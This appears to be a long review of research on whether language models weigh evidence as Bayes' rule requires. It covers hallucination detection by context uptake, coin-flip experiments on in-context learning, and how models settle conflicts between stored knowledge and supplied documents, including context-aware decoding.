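When a language model answers a question, its trained parameters can be treated as the prior, and the documents and tool results in its context as the evidence. A confabulation could then occur because the model gives too much weight to the prior and too little to the evidence.

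### Measuring what the context contributes

Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measurement. Context uptake is the distance between the model's probabilities for an answer with the supplied document and without it:

uptake = D(P(answer | question, document) ‖ P(answer | question))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Bhatt approximates it by the difference between the answer's log probability with and without the document. Suppose a document gives the day of a meeting as Tuesday. If "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.9 with the document and 0.1 without it, the difference is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. If the model answers "Monday" with a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.5 without it, the difference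 is only about 0.18, which suggests that the answer did not come from the document.

The detector combines uptake with other signals. One, which Bhatt calls stress, tests whether the document still seems to support a claim after the claim is reworded. The test set was 200 items from HaluBench, each with a question, a document and an answer. Half of the answers were hallucinations.

| Version of the detector | AUROC |
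|---|---|
| Signals combined by a fixed rule | 0.80 |
| Classifier trained on the basic signals | 0.83 |
| Classifier with three added signals | 0.87 |

The most useful signal was uptake adjusted for the answer's share of names, numbers and technical terms, which is where most invented details occur. Another signal measured how similar the model's explanations were when it had to explain several times why a claim was true. This did not help to identify true claims, because the explanations for false claims were also consistent with one another.

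These figures support the theory only weakly. With 200 items, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, and Bhatt doesn't describe holding back items to test the trained classifiers, so their scores may be too high. The fixed rule avoids that problem, but its score of 0.80 comes from several signals combined, so it doesn't show how well uptake works alone.

Uptake also doesn't always indicate whether an answer is correct. If a document confirms that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model that already knew this will show almost no uptake, although its answer is correct and supported. A model that misreads a document can show high uptake and be wrong. Bhatt predicts both high and low uptake for factual answers, arguing in one passage that they depend heavily on the context and in the next that they need little divergence because stored knowledge and context agree. Uptake is most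 informative when stored knowledge and context disagree.

### How well the analogy holds

An overweighted prior explains some confabulations much better than others. When a model is asked for the obscure chemist's birthday, the prior is nearly flat and the prompt contains no evidence, so giving the prior less weight would not help. A Bayesian observer in this position would report great uncertainty. The model errs by picking one date from a wide spread of probabilities and stating it as fact.

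A strong prior should instead make the model give the same wrong answer on most runs, as with a common misconception, and keep giving it when the prompt contains moderately good evidence against it. Stronger evidence should eventually change the answer. In practice, a better document can correct an error from a strong prior, while an error from a flat prior calls for abstention or a search.

In other cases the theory only renames familiar facts. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, argues that brains and language models both hallucinate because they use prediction to fill gaps in incomplete information, and that this may be an inherent feature of intelligence. The essay reports no experiments, and almost any error would fit its account. A researcher who attributes a false answer to a strong prior needs to measure the prior's strength independently of that answer. Powers and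 colleagues could partly check ν by comparing it with whether people heard voices in daily life. Kulveit and colleagues don't identify anything in a language model that corresponds to precision.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss another objection, from Giovanni Pezzulo and co-authors, who argue that living things learn by acting for a purpose and predicting the results, which grounds their knowledge in experience and gives them a sense of what matters, whereas a model learns from text that others wrote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference may mostly disappear as the loop between action and observation tightens. Barros adds that people can check one sense against another or turn on a light, while a model needs engineers to provide a search tool or fact-checker. Agents now have such tools, which reduces this difference, but an agent benefits only if it uses the tool and gives the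 result enough weight.

Human memories lack source labels, so people have to infer whether they perceived something or imagined it, a process called reality monitoring. The program that runs an agent can record exactly which text came from a tool and which the model wrote, so an agent could in principle have better information about sources than a person does. These labels don't cover knowledge stored in the model's parameters, which contain no reliable record of which document a fact came from, or whether it came from any. The labels also don't ensure that the model relies less on its own earlier guesses than on search results.

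Predictive processing remains unsettled as a theory of the brain. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* notes that researchers have few direct measurements of the processes thought to carry predictions and errors in the human brain. Language models are easier to study in this respect because an experimenter can read their probabilities before and after adding evidence of known reliability, then compare the change with what Bayes' rule requires.

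## How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

The first term on the right is the prior. To check whether a language model follows the rule, researchers need a problem in which they can work out every term. A coin with an unknown bias is one of the simplest. Suppose an observer starts out considering every rate of heads from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the observer should expect heads on the next toss with probability

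(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

One head in two tosses gives an estimate of 2/4, and twenty heads in forty tosses give 21/42, so both estimates are 0.5. After eight more heads, the first rises to 10/12, or 0.83, but the second rises only to 29/50, or 0.58. The two beliefs differ in evidence weight, which is the number of new observations an existing belief counts for when someone updates it. Like precision in the temperature example, evidence weight determines how far new evidence moves an estimate, and it can't be inferred from the estimate alone.

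People often depart from the rule, and the economist David Grether devised a formula that describes how. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use it to simulate such people with language models. For the odds of a hypothesis, it becomes

posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵅ × (likelihood ratio)ᵝ

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, α and β are both 1. If the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 4, Bayes' rule gives even odds. Someone with an α of 2 and a β of 1 overweights the prior and stays at 1 to 4.

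### Examples in the prompt as evidence

A language model often does a task better after reading a few worked examples in its prompt, although its parameters don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that it arises because documents are coherent. A document that starts as a recipe usually continues as one, so a model trained to predict text learns to infer from the opening what kind of document it is continuing. Given examples in a prompt, the model infers the concept they share in the same way. Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence, and two types of neural network did learn from examples in the prompt. But the results depended on the order of the examples, which wouldn't matter to an observer who treated them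 as independent.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) uses coin flips for a more exact test, reading the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from small open models. Before any flips, every model favoured heads. Base models still gave heads a probability of about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different rate. Actual flips had more effect than a stated rate. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but a hundred didn't remove the error completely.

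The researchers then used 100 flips of a coin whose rate of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models adapted faster than Bayes' rule allows for a fixed coin. Multiplying the counts of earlier heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip gave a better fit, with γ between 0.31 and 0.91. This discount limits the evidence a belief can contain to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ) flips, which is about 11 at 0.91 and fewer than 2 at 0.31.

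Gupta and colleagues still consider the models' updating broadly Bayesian and attribute most of the errors to poor priors. Discounting old flips is sensible if a coin's bias may change, as it did here. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish a model that allows for change from one that underweights old evidence in general.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had already applied a stricter test and concluded that the answer was no. Suppose a coin has come up heads three times in four, so that the correct prediction is 4/6, or 0.67. If the observer now imagines one more toss, the prediction becomes 5/7 after an imagined head and 4/7 after an imagined tail. The imagined head has a probability of 2/3, so the average prediction is

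2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 0.67

exactly as before. Imagined tosses contain no information and shouldn't change the prediction on average. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian observer has it when the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, 50 real tosses and had them generate more. Most models satisfied the property across 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more common across 100. This is partly because a longer sequence gives a model more chances to depart from the pattern. A model with a 1% chance of departing at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

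When the average prediction drifts, the model has in effect created evidence by reading its own output. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". They also found that GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few real tosses, and that its uncertainty then shrank too slowly as more tosses were added.

Under Bayes' rule, each independent example adds the same amount, on average, to the log-odds of the right hypothesis. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour with a formula in which the total added grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below 1. With a power of one half, for instance, 100 examples would count ten times as much as one. In the same formula, steering the model's activations adds a constant to the log-odds,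 just as a different prior would.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In all three groups' experiments, the models' predictions moved towards the evidence. Gupta and colleagues fitted a separate discount to each model and compared its predictions with the formula one at a time. Falck and colleagues required a whole run of predictions to be consistent, which is a stricter test. Both the discount and the power law imply that a long series of examples counts for less than it should under Bayes' rule. None of the groups tested whether the same evidence has the same weight when it appears in a different form.

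### The same tosses as a record and as a summary

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each prompt described a coin with a fixed but unknown rate of heads, then gave either a record listing 64 tosses in order or a summary stating only the numbers of heads and tails. Under Bayes' rule, both lead to the same belief. The researchers distinguish the content of that belief (the current estimate) from its weight.

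To measure the weight, they added *m* = 16 new tosses, 25% or 75% of them heads, and looked at how far the estimate moved. They repeated this for different proportions of heads in the old tosses and fitted

new estimate = *c* + *a* × (old proportion of heads) + *S* × (new proportion of heads)

Here *a* is the influence that the old tosses still have and *S* is the influence of the new ones. The weight is

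*w* = *m* × *a* ÷ *S*

For an ideal observer, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 16 × 4 = 64. If the two proportions influenced a model equally, *w* would be 16, as if there had been only 16 old tosses instead of 64. If a model reports every probability too close to 50%, *a* and *S* shrink by the same factor, so *w* stays the same.

The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal observer would have a weight of 64 in every cell of the table.

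| Model | Next 100 tosses: record | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
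| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models thus gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when they were shown as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 when they were shown as a summary. (Gemma-3-27B gave too few usable answers to the question about 100 tosses.) The difference also appears without any fitting. The researchers paired records and summaries that had produced next-toss estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one.

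The wording of the question matters even more when the prompt attributes the rate to a source. When the question was about the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate stayed at the stated rate after 16 contrary tosses. When the question was about the next toss, the model gave the same statement as much weight as 54 observations.

Li and colleagues also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the token probability of heads follows a record of 64 tosses fairly closely (slope 0.74) but does not respond to a stated rate. The number the model gives for the next 100 tosses follows the stated rate almost exactly (slope 0.99) and barely changes with the record (slope 0.02). This difference can partly explain why examples outweighed statements in Gupta and colleagues' earlier study, which measured token probabilities.

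### Larger models and written counts

On average, the weight the models gave the summary was off by a factor of 2.1 in models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. The kind of error changed with model size. The three smallest models gave a summary of 64 tosses between 0.7 and 3.5 times as much weight as a summary of 8, when the correct ratio was eight. They used the proportion in the summary but made little use of the number of tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the weight grew fifteenfold when the question was about 100 tosses, far past the correct value. Qwen3-235B often ignored the new tosses. When it answered that question after a summary, it repeated the old proportion 74% of the time.

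Li and colleagues propose that the models don't store a count of the evidence behind an estimate and have to reconstruct it from the text each time they answer. If so, a larger model may process the text differently but still has no stored count. In one test, they hid the first 48 tosses of a record from all the text after the record. Llama-3.1-8B's weight fell by about 70%, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 visible.

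They also used steering to shift the estimates of two 8B models without any tosses to support the shift. Sixteen new tosses removed at least three quarters of it, while a difference produced by real records kept more than 40% of its size. Qwen3.8-27B was an exception and kept a steered shift at least as well as one produced by real records. This may be because most of its layers carry information forward by a different mechanism, but the experiment can't separate this from other differences between the models. The researchers wrote down seven predictions before running the larger models. Predictions about what sets the weight held in five of six cases, but those about the exact pattern held in only three of eight.

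The error nearly disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total, which gives the old tosses their proper weight. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form, compared with 16 to 107 when the same models answered the next-toss question directly.

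The models had to count the tosses in a record themselves and sometimes miscounted. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, the miscount implied a different result from the true count, and 179 of these answers followed the miscount. Counting also takes many tokens. A record with new tosses took a median of about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens, depending on the model, and a summary took less than half as many.

Three proprietary models came much closer to 64. GPT-6 Sol weighted the record as 67 to 72 tosses, but the summary as only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon's weights were between 58 and 64, and Claude Opus 5.5's were 66 in both forms. Claude reasoned briefly before nearly every reply, whereas the researchers had switched reasoning off in the other two. Qwen3-235B's weights ranged from 16 to 103 in the same reply format, so the format doesn't explain the improvement. Outsiders can't identify the cause because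 the companies don't publish these models' designs.

Agents on long tasks often replace their logs with summaries to save space. After this change, an agent built on an open model may keep its current estimate but revise it more or less readily than before. A fixed correction would not help, because the direction of the error differs between models and questions.

### Training on a Bayesian program's answers

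In a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which one the user preferred. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The program assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities after every choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. In the fifth round it picks the user's favourite only 81% of the time, because four choices often leave several sets of preferences possible.

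*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two models from that work, both based on Gemma 2 9B. On new conversations, the model trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the model trained on the users' true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. The original model's agreement was close to the one third expected by chance.

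A plausible reason for the gap is that a model can always work out the program's recommendation from the evidence, whereas the true answers in early rounds depend on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed. But part of the gap comes from the measure, which is agreement with the program that one of the models learned from, not with the user.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained probes to decode each model's estimates of the users' preferences from its activations, then put these estimates into the program's formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on the program's answers, this raised agreement only to 86%, so the model was already using nearly all the information the probes could find. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its activations contained more information about the preferences than it used.

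Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the inferred preferences inside the model trained on the program's answers, and its recommendation usually changed as the program's would have. The same replacement had little systematic effect on the other model. They conclude that Bayesian training improves both a model's inferences and how it acts on them.

Both models gave their chosen flight a higher probability than the program did. The model trained on the program's answers gave its choice an average probability of 74%, compared with 46% for the program. These are probabilities of recommending a flight, not of being right, so they don't directly measure overconfidence. They do show that a model can be trained on a cautious program's choices without becoming as cautious. Each recommendation in the training data names one flight and doesn't show how close the alternatives were.

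### Evidence from laboratories and courtrooms

Real evidence varies in relevance and reliability. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from published biological data, with about 96,000 hypotheses, half of them true by design. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 related results, but not the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.

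GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Their probabilities were too low overall and changed too much in response to each result.

To measure the second problem, the researchers calculated the factor by which a model's changes in log-odds should be multiplied to fit the outcomes. A factor of 1 would mean the updates were the right size, and a factor below 1 would mean they were too large. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, had a factor of 0.13. If a result moved this model from 50% to 91% (odds of 10 to 1), the corrected estimate would be about 57% (odds of 1.35 to 1). The two frontier models also overreacted, though less.

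Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score. This raised the factor to 0.89, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. Another trained version had the best Brier score, 0.177, but a factor of only 0.41, so good probabilities overall don't guarantee updates of the right size. When they trained a model on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, its calibration largely carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every field.

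Cheng and colleagues tested language models on criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. They revealed the evidence in three rounds, starting with the items most favourable to one side, and asked the models to judge the defendant's guilt. Larger models such as GPT-5 responded to the strength of the evidence and were partly insensitive to its order. Their probabilities correlated moderately with those from Bayes' rule, while smaller models did worse. The comparison depends on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the strength of each item, although human raters largely agreed with its ratings.

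### From coins to facts

A model could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still confabulate. In the example of the obscure chemist's birthday, the error comes after any updating, when the model states one date as fact. The coin experiments don't test this step because they ask for a probability. The flight task requires a choice but doesn't let the model abstain.

Stored facts also lack a reference value like the 64 in the coin experiments. Nobody knows how many training documents support a model's belief about a composer's birthday, how many of those documents are copies of one another, or how firmly an ideal reader of the same text would hold the belief. Li and colleagues tested only beliefs they had set through the prompt or the activations. They suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on individual outcomes and the other directly on the probability, and comparing how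 quickly each changes its prediction when given contrary evidence. This would be a first measurement of the weight of trained beliefs.

Some of the findings should still apply to factual claims. A model can base its answer on a written number even when the number is wrong, so an invented figure in an agent's notes could mislead it as much as a miscount did with the coins. A model may also make two claims with 80% confidence but need much more evidence to change its answer on one than on the other. Asking the model how sure it is won't reveal this difference, but giving it a document that contradicts each claim might. The size of the change wouldn't show whether a claim is true, however, since some models overreact to evidence in general, and a model may hold on to a common misconception as firmly as to a fact.

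## When stored knowledge and supplied documents disagree

In the coin experiments, researchers put both the old belief and the new evidence into the prompt. But a belief about a real fact is usually stored in the model's parameters, so researchers measure its strength by contradicting it. In the standard experiment, they ask the model a question without any documents, ask it again with a document that gives a different answer, and record which answer it chooses. The model can fail by repeating an outdated memory despite a correct document, or by dropping a correct memory because of a false document.

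### Swapping names in documents

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced a version that many later studies copied. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a document, replaced the answer throughout the document with another name, and asked again. In one altered document, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model still answered that the country had fought Germany. The researchers summarised the results with the memorisation ratio:

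stored answers ÷ (stored answers + answers taken from the document)

The ratio leaves out replies that match neither source.

Their main model was a version of T5, trained to answer questions from retrieved documents. Its ratio was 27% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training, but only 1.5% on those whose answers had not, so the model kept to stored answers mainly when it had recently been trained on them. For answers that had appeared in training, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

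Models trained with less relevant documents relied more on memory. This is reasonable, since a model learns to rely less on documents if they were usually unhelpful in training. Adding altered documents to the training data reduced the reliance on memory, cutting the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers also rose, from 33% to 40%.

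### Stubbornness and gullibility in the same model

A swapped name can leave clues that a passage is wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, cite a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly kept their stored answers when they read such passages. The researchers then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting each false answer, and both models usually accepted the false answer.

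They also mixed these passages with others that supported the stored answer. The table gives the memorisation ratio on PopQA's factual questions.

| Passages shown | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against the stored answer | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Two for | 99.8% | 99.8% |

GPT-4 seems to accept opposing evidence too readily in the first row and to resist it too strongly in the third. Xie and colleagues attribute the resistance to confirmation bias, but a Bayesian observer applying a single rule in both cases could show the same pattern. Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the stored answer, and each passage has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the answer it supports. One opposing passage changes the odds to 9 to 100, which leaves the stored answer with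 a probability of 8%. Adding a passage that supports the stored answer cancels the first and restores the probability to 90%.

The order of the passages also affected most of the models' answers, which breaks this rule. Given one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, Llama2-7B kept that answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

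### Confidence and plausibility in ClashEval

In these tests the researchers contradicted the stored answer whether or not it was true, so a model could score well by always trusting the document over its memory. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also measured which source was right. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, news and sports records, and supplied each document both unaltered and with the answer changed by various amounts.

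One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own, but adopted the correct figure of 30 mg when given the reference document. When the figure in the document was altered, GPT-4o adopted 45 mg but kept its own answer over 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the dataset, models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. This protects them against absurd errors, but they can still accept a dose 50% higher than the correct one.

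Models were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when their own answer had a higher token probability. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the model and subject. At −0.45, a model is 4.5 percentage points less likely to adopt the document's answer when its own has a probability of 80% rather than 70%.

When the model's stored answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at distinguishing correct documents from wrong ones, rather than just less likely to follow documents in general.

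### When the task decides which source should win

A model is sometimes right to follow a false document. Someone who asks what a novel gives as the capital of France wants the novel's answer. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compared five kinds of task, using the same conflicting facts in each. The model had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, report both views, or answer from two conflicting passages.

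The researchers varied how plausible the contradiction was. For example, if a model's stored answer is that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party held by aliens. Conflicts had little effect on copying but impaired performance on tasks that required knowledge.

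GPT-5.2 had particular difficulty ignoring the passage. Told to use only its own knowledge, it chose its stored answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer. This fell to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When GPT-5.2 instead had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its knowledge.

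Repeating a passage increased models' reliance on it about as much as adding an explanation of why the passage was right. Repetition adds no evidence, so it helps only when the task is to follow the passage.

Stored knowledge can also interfere when a model grades another model's work. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether toothache could be treated at home, and the answer key required only "yes". When a reply repeated the passage's advice, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A user would welcome that objection from an adviser, but it made the score an inaccurate measure of how well the reply matched the key.

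### How often and how consistently a fact appeared in training

A stored fact might resist contradiction because it appeared often in the training text or because it always appeared in the same form. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to separate these explanations with 450 PopQA questions and five models. The study used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appeared in the training text. To estimate consistency, it counted edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, taking more edits to mean less consistency.

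The two measures were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.002). In a statistical model that included both, only page views predicted resistance to a contradicting document. This is only weak evidence that consistency doesn't matter, because the edit counts covered everything about a person or film, not just the fact in question, and most of the facts were stable ones, such as a film's director. Consistency could matter more for facts that change, such as who holds an office.

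The experiment also compared how the model responded to a false sentence with no other context, after the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, and with an instruction to use its own knowledge. Each cell shows how often the model adopted the false answer, first for obscure subjects and then for well-known ones.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
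|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 95.3% → 71.7% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.0% → 94.5% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% | 76.5% → 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 84.6% → 53.8% | 55.9% → 27.3% |

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers got contradictory results because they studied different situations. The table supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted almost every false answer in the first column and almost none in the third. A study of either situation alone would misrepresent the model's behavior.

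The reasons for the differences are less certain. The prompt in the middle column introduced the sentence with "New source disagrees", which the first prompt did not contain. That phrase, as well as the model's earlier answer, may have made the model more cautious. The third prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors, so the model had information about the source's reliability as well as a different task.

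### Sensitivity to wording

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models generally relied more on memory, as in the 2021 study. But some small models followed the prompt only because they had no stored answer to contradict it. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test unaided.

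Other patterns varied by model. In 17 of the 31 models, memory was clearly stronger for countries that are mentioned more often, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such relation. Post-training made the Qwen3 models rely on memory 12.7 percentage points less on average, but it made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 rely on it 20.9 points more.

Small changes to the prompt sometimes mattered more than any of this. Replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed models' reliance on memory by up to 95 points. Putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of following the statement from 29% to 93% but lowered the rate in several other models. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. "Stubbornness" measured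 with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will treat documents elsewhere.

### Context-aware decoding

If a model relies too much on memory, a developer can shift the balance without retraining it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference. For a question *x*, a document *c* and a possible answer *y*, the new probability is proportional to

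p(y | c, x)^(1+α) ÷ p(y | x)^α

The software applies this one token at a time. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives the document more influence. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for conflicts between documents and memory.

Suppose the document's answer has a probability of 0.4 with the document and 0.1 without it, while the stored answer has 0.6 and 0.9. With α = 1, the scores are

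document's answer: 0.4² ÷ 0.1 = 1.6

stored answer: 0.6² ÷ 0.9 = 0.4

Dividing each score by their sum, 2.0, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The method has reversed the model's choice.

Odds make the connection to Bayes' rule clearer. The document raised the odds of its answer from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of 6, and context-aware decoding multiplies by that factor again to give 4. In general,

new odds = odds without the document × (factor)^(1+α)

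With α = 1, the method therefore counts the document twice, as if a second, independent document had supported the same answer equally strongly. This corrects a model that gave the document half the weight it should have, but it makes a model overconfident if that model had already weighed the document correctly.

None of these quantities depends on whether the document is true, so if the stored answer in the example is right and the document is false, the calculation still lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.2. In the method's best-known result, LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap rose from 9.6 to 37.7. NQ-Swap replaces names in its documents and counts the replacement as the correct answer, so the higher score means the model became about four times as likely to repeat a false statement.

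Context-aware decoding can also do harm when document and memory agree. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested it on six newer models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted stored facts but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 7.1% of previously correct answers wrong. For example, when asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered Rashida Jones under ordinary decoding but gave the character's name, "Zooey Rice", under context-aware decoding.

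The formula explains such errors. Suppose the passage lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.9 and raises that of a wrong phrase it contains from 0.01 to 0.1. With α = 1, the wrong phrase becomes the more likely output, with a probability of 0.55, because the passage made it ten times as likely. The right answer gets no such boost, since the model already gave it a high probability without the passage.

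Lee and colleagues reduced this side effect by making two comparisons. One swaps in an unrelated passage, and the other swaps the instruction to use the passage for one to ignore it. Their method gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it made 3.7% of the right answers wrong and took about three times as much computation as ordinary decoding. Models using the method still follow false passages, so Lee and colleagues advise developers to check documents from sources outside their control before using it.

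### What correct arbitration would require

To choose well between memory and a document, a model needs an estimate of how reliable each one is. Suppose its stored answers to a certain kind of question are right with probability *m*, documents of a certain kind are right with probability *d*, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the document is right and memory wrong, rather than the reverse, are

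*d*(1 − *m*) ÷ *m*(1 − *d*)

When a model's stored knowledge and a supplied document disagree, the more reliable source is more likely to be right, so the model should prefer it. The model may also need to abstain, because both sources could be wrong. For example, if each source is independently right 60% of the time and they never give the same wrong answer, then each is right in 37.5% of their disagreements, and both are wrong in the remaining 25%.

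Token probabilities are a poor estimate of *m*. In ClashEval, GPT-4o's unaided answers had an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% were right. On recent news, the average probability was 46.9%, and 8.8% were right. For *d*, the experiments suggest that models rely on how coherent a document is and how close its answer is to their own. ChatGPT's passages showed that coherence is easy to fake, and a true report of a surprising event may differ greatly from anything the model has stored.

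Even a crude estimate of a model's confidence can help it choose between its stored answer and the document's. Wu and colleagues compared the token probabilities of the answers a model gave with and without the document. They converted each probability to a percentile, because the two kinds were distributed very differently, and kept the answer that ranked higher. On questions where at least one source was right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its stored answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. ClashEval, the dataset they used, contains many more false documents than a model would normally be given, which favours any method that makes the model rely more on memory. With mostly accurate documents, this method could lower accuracy.

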